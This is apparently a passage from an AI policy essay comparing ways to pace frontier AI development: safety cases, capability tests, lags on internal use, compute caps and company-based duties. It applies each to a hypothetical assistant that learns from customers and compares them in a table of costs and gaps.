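In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, and that thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never built a dangerous model. A rule that takes effect only when danger is near may also leave too little time to stop. He adds that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to approve, and companies might continue as before with official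 approval. These are strong objections to using safety cases alone, but weaker ones to testing as a supplement, because a test can reveal a danger even if it can't rule one out.

For the assistant, a monthly merge gives evaluators a fixed version to test and a month to test it, though they could test only a sample of the adapters. The privacy risk is small if evaluators see only the models, though a model trained on customers' text may repeat some of it. Testing also covers improvements from notes and longer reasoning, if evaluators include them.

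Capability rules can also apply to how a company uses its own models. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss making companies wait before using new models for AI research. With a six-month lag, the assistant's developers would have to do their research with the version from six merges ago, even if customers already had the newest one. A freeze would instead forbid research with any model above a fixed level of ability. Elifland and romeo consider caps on research compute about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag or freeze would have longer-term benefits.

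A lag for internal use replaces the line between training and inference with one between inference for customers and inference for the company's own research. Lifland points out that an auditor would then have to check that publicly available models were not being used for research that later returned to the company. The company might also use another company's model.

IFP, an American think tank, would make pacing conditional. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would shift compute and talent away from that research, for example towards inference and new applications. This assumes that moving compute to inference is safe, but the assistant learns from its customers. In Dean and Larsen's two examples, other customer inference grows from 19% to 51% of compute. If the assistant's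 service grew by the same factor and the company still trained on 1% of its tokens, the assistant would learn from about 2.7 times as much text.

Rules could also apply to whole companies, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue threshold. A company above the threshold would have the same duties for its adapters, notes and merged models, so nobody would have to decide which of them counts as training. The rules would not cover smaller companies that build on someone else's model, and a large company could avoid them by moving work to an outside supplier.

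Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and extend it internationally later. To the objection that China would catch up, they reply that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. This argument is plausible as long as Chinese companies depend on American advances, but it weakens as they make more of their own.

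### The assistant under each rule

| Rule | What the company would have to do | What the rule would miss | Privacy cost | Are the tools ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only verification | drop the adapters or get the update procedure approved; merge at a training site | learning through notes; answers used as training data elsewhere | low, unless customers' text goes to the training site | prototypes of parts; full system one to two years away |
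| Evidence about every workload | record every answer, adapter update and merge | what a correctly recorded model can do | verifier sees little, but the company has reason to keep conversations | working draft |
| Compute by purpose | report training and the sessions it draws on | large gains from little compute | auditors may need transcripts | logging is feasible now; robust auditing is still a proposal |
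| Direct governance of inference | identify customers, confirm the model and adapter, filter requests | slow growth in general ability | high | many exist, but none is adequate against a highly capable state |
| Capability tests | test each merged model and a sample of adapters | abilities the tests fail to bring out | low | tests exist; convincing safety cases don't |
| Company-based duties | cover all its models and updates | smaller companies and outside suppliers | depends on the duties | legal models exist; independent checks are limited |

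Anyone with undeclared chips could evade most of these rules by training or running a model on them. Duties placed on companies are harder to evade this way domestically, because a government can question employees, read contracts and punish false statements. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop pacing tools. Willing employees could help an auditor find work missing from the logs, but a foreign inspector could not count on such help from people in a state-run project.
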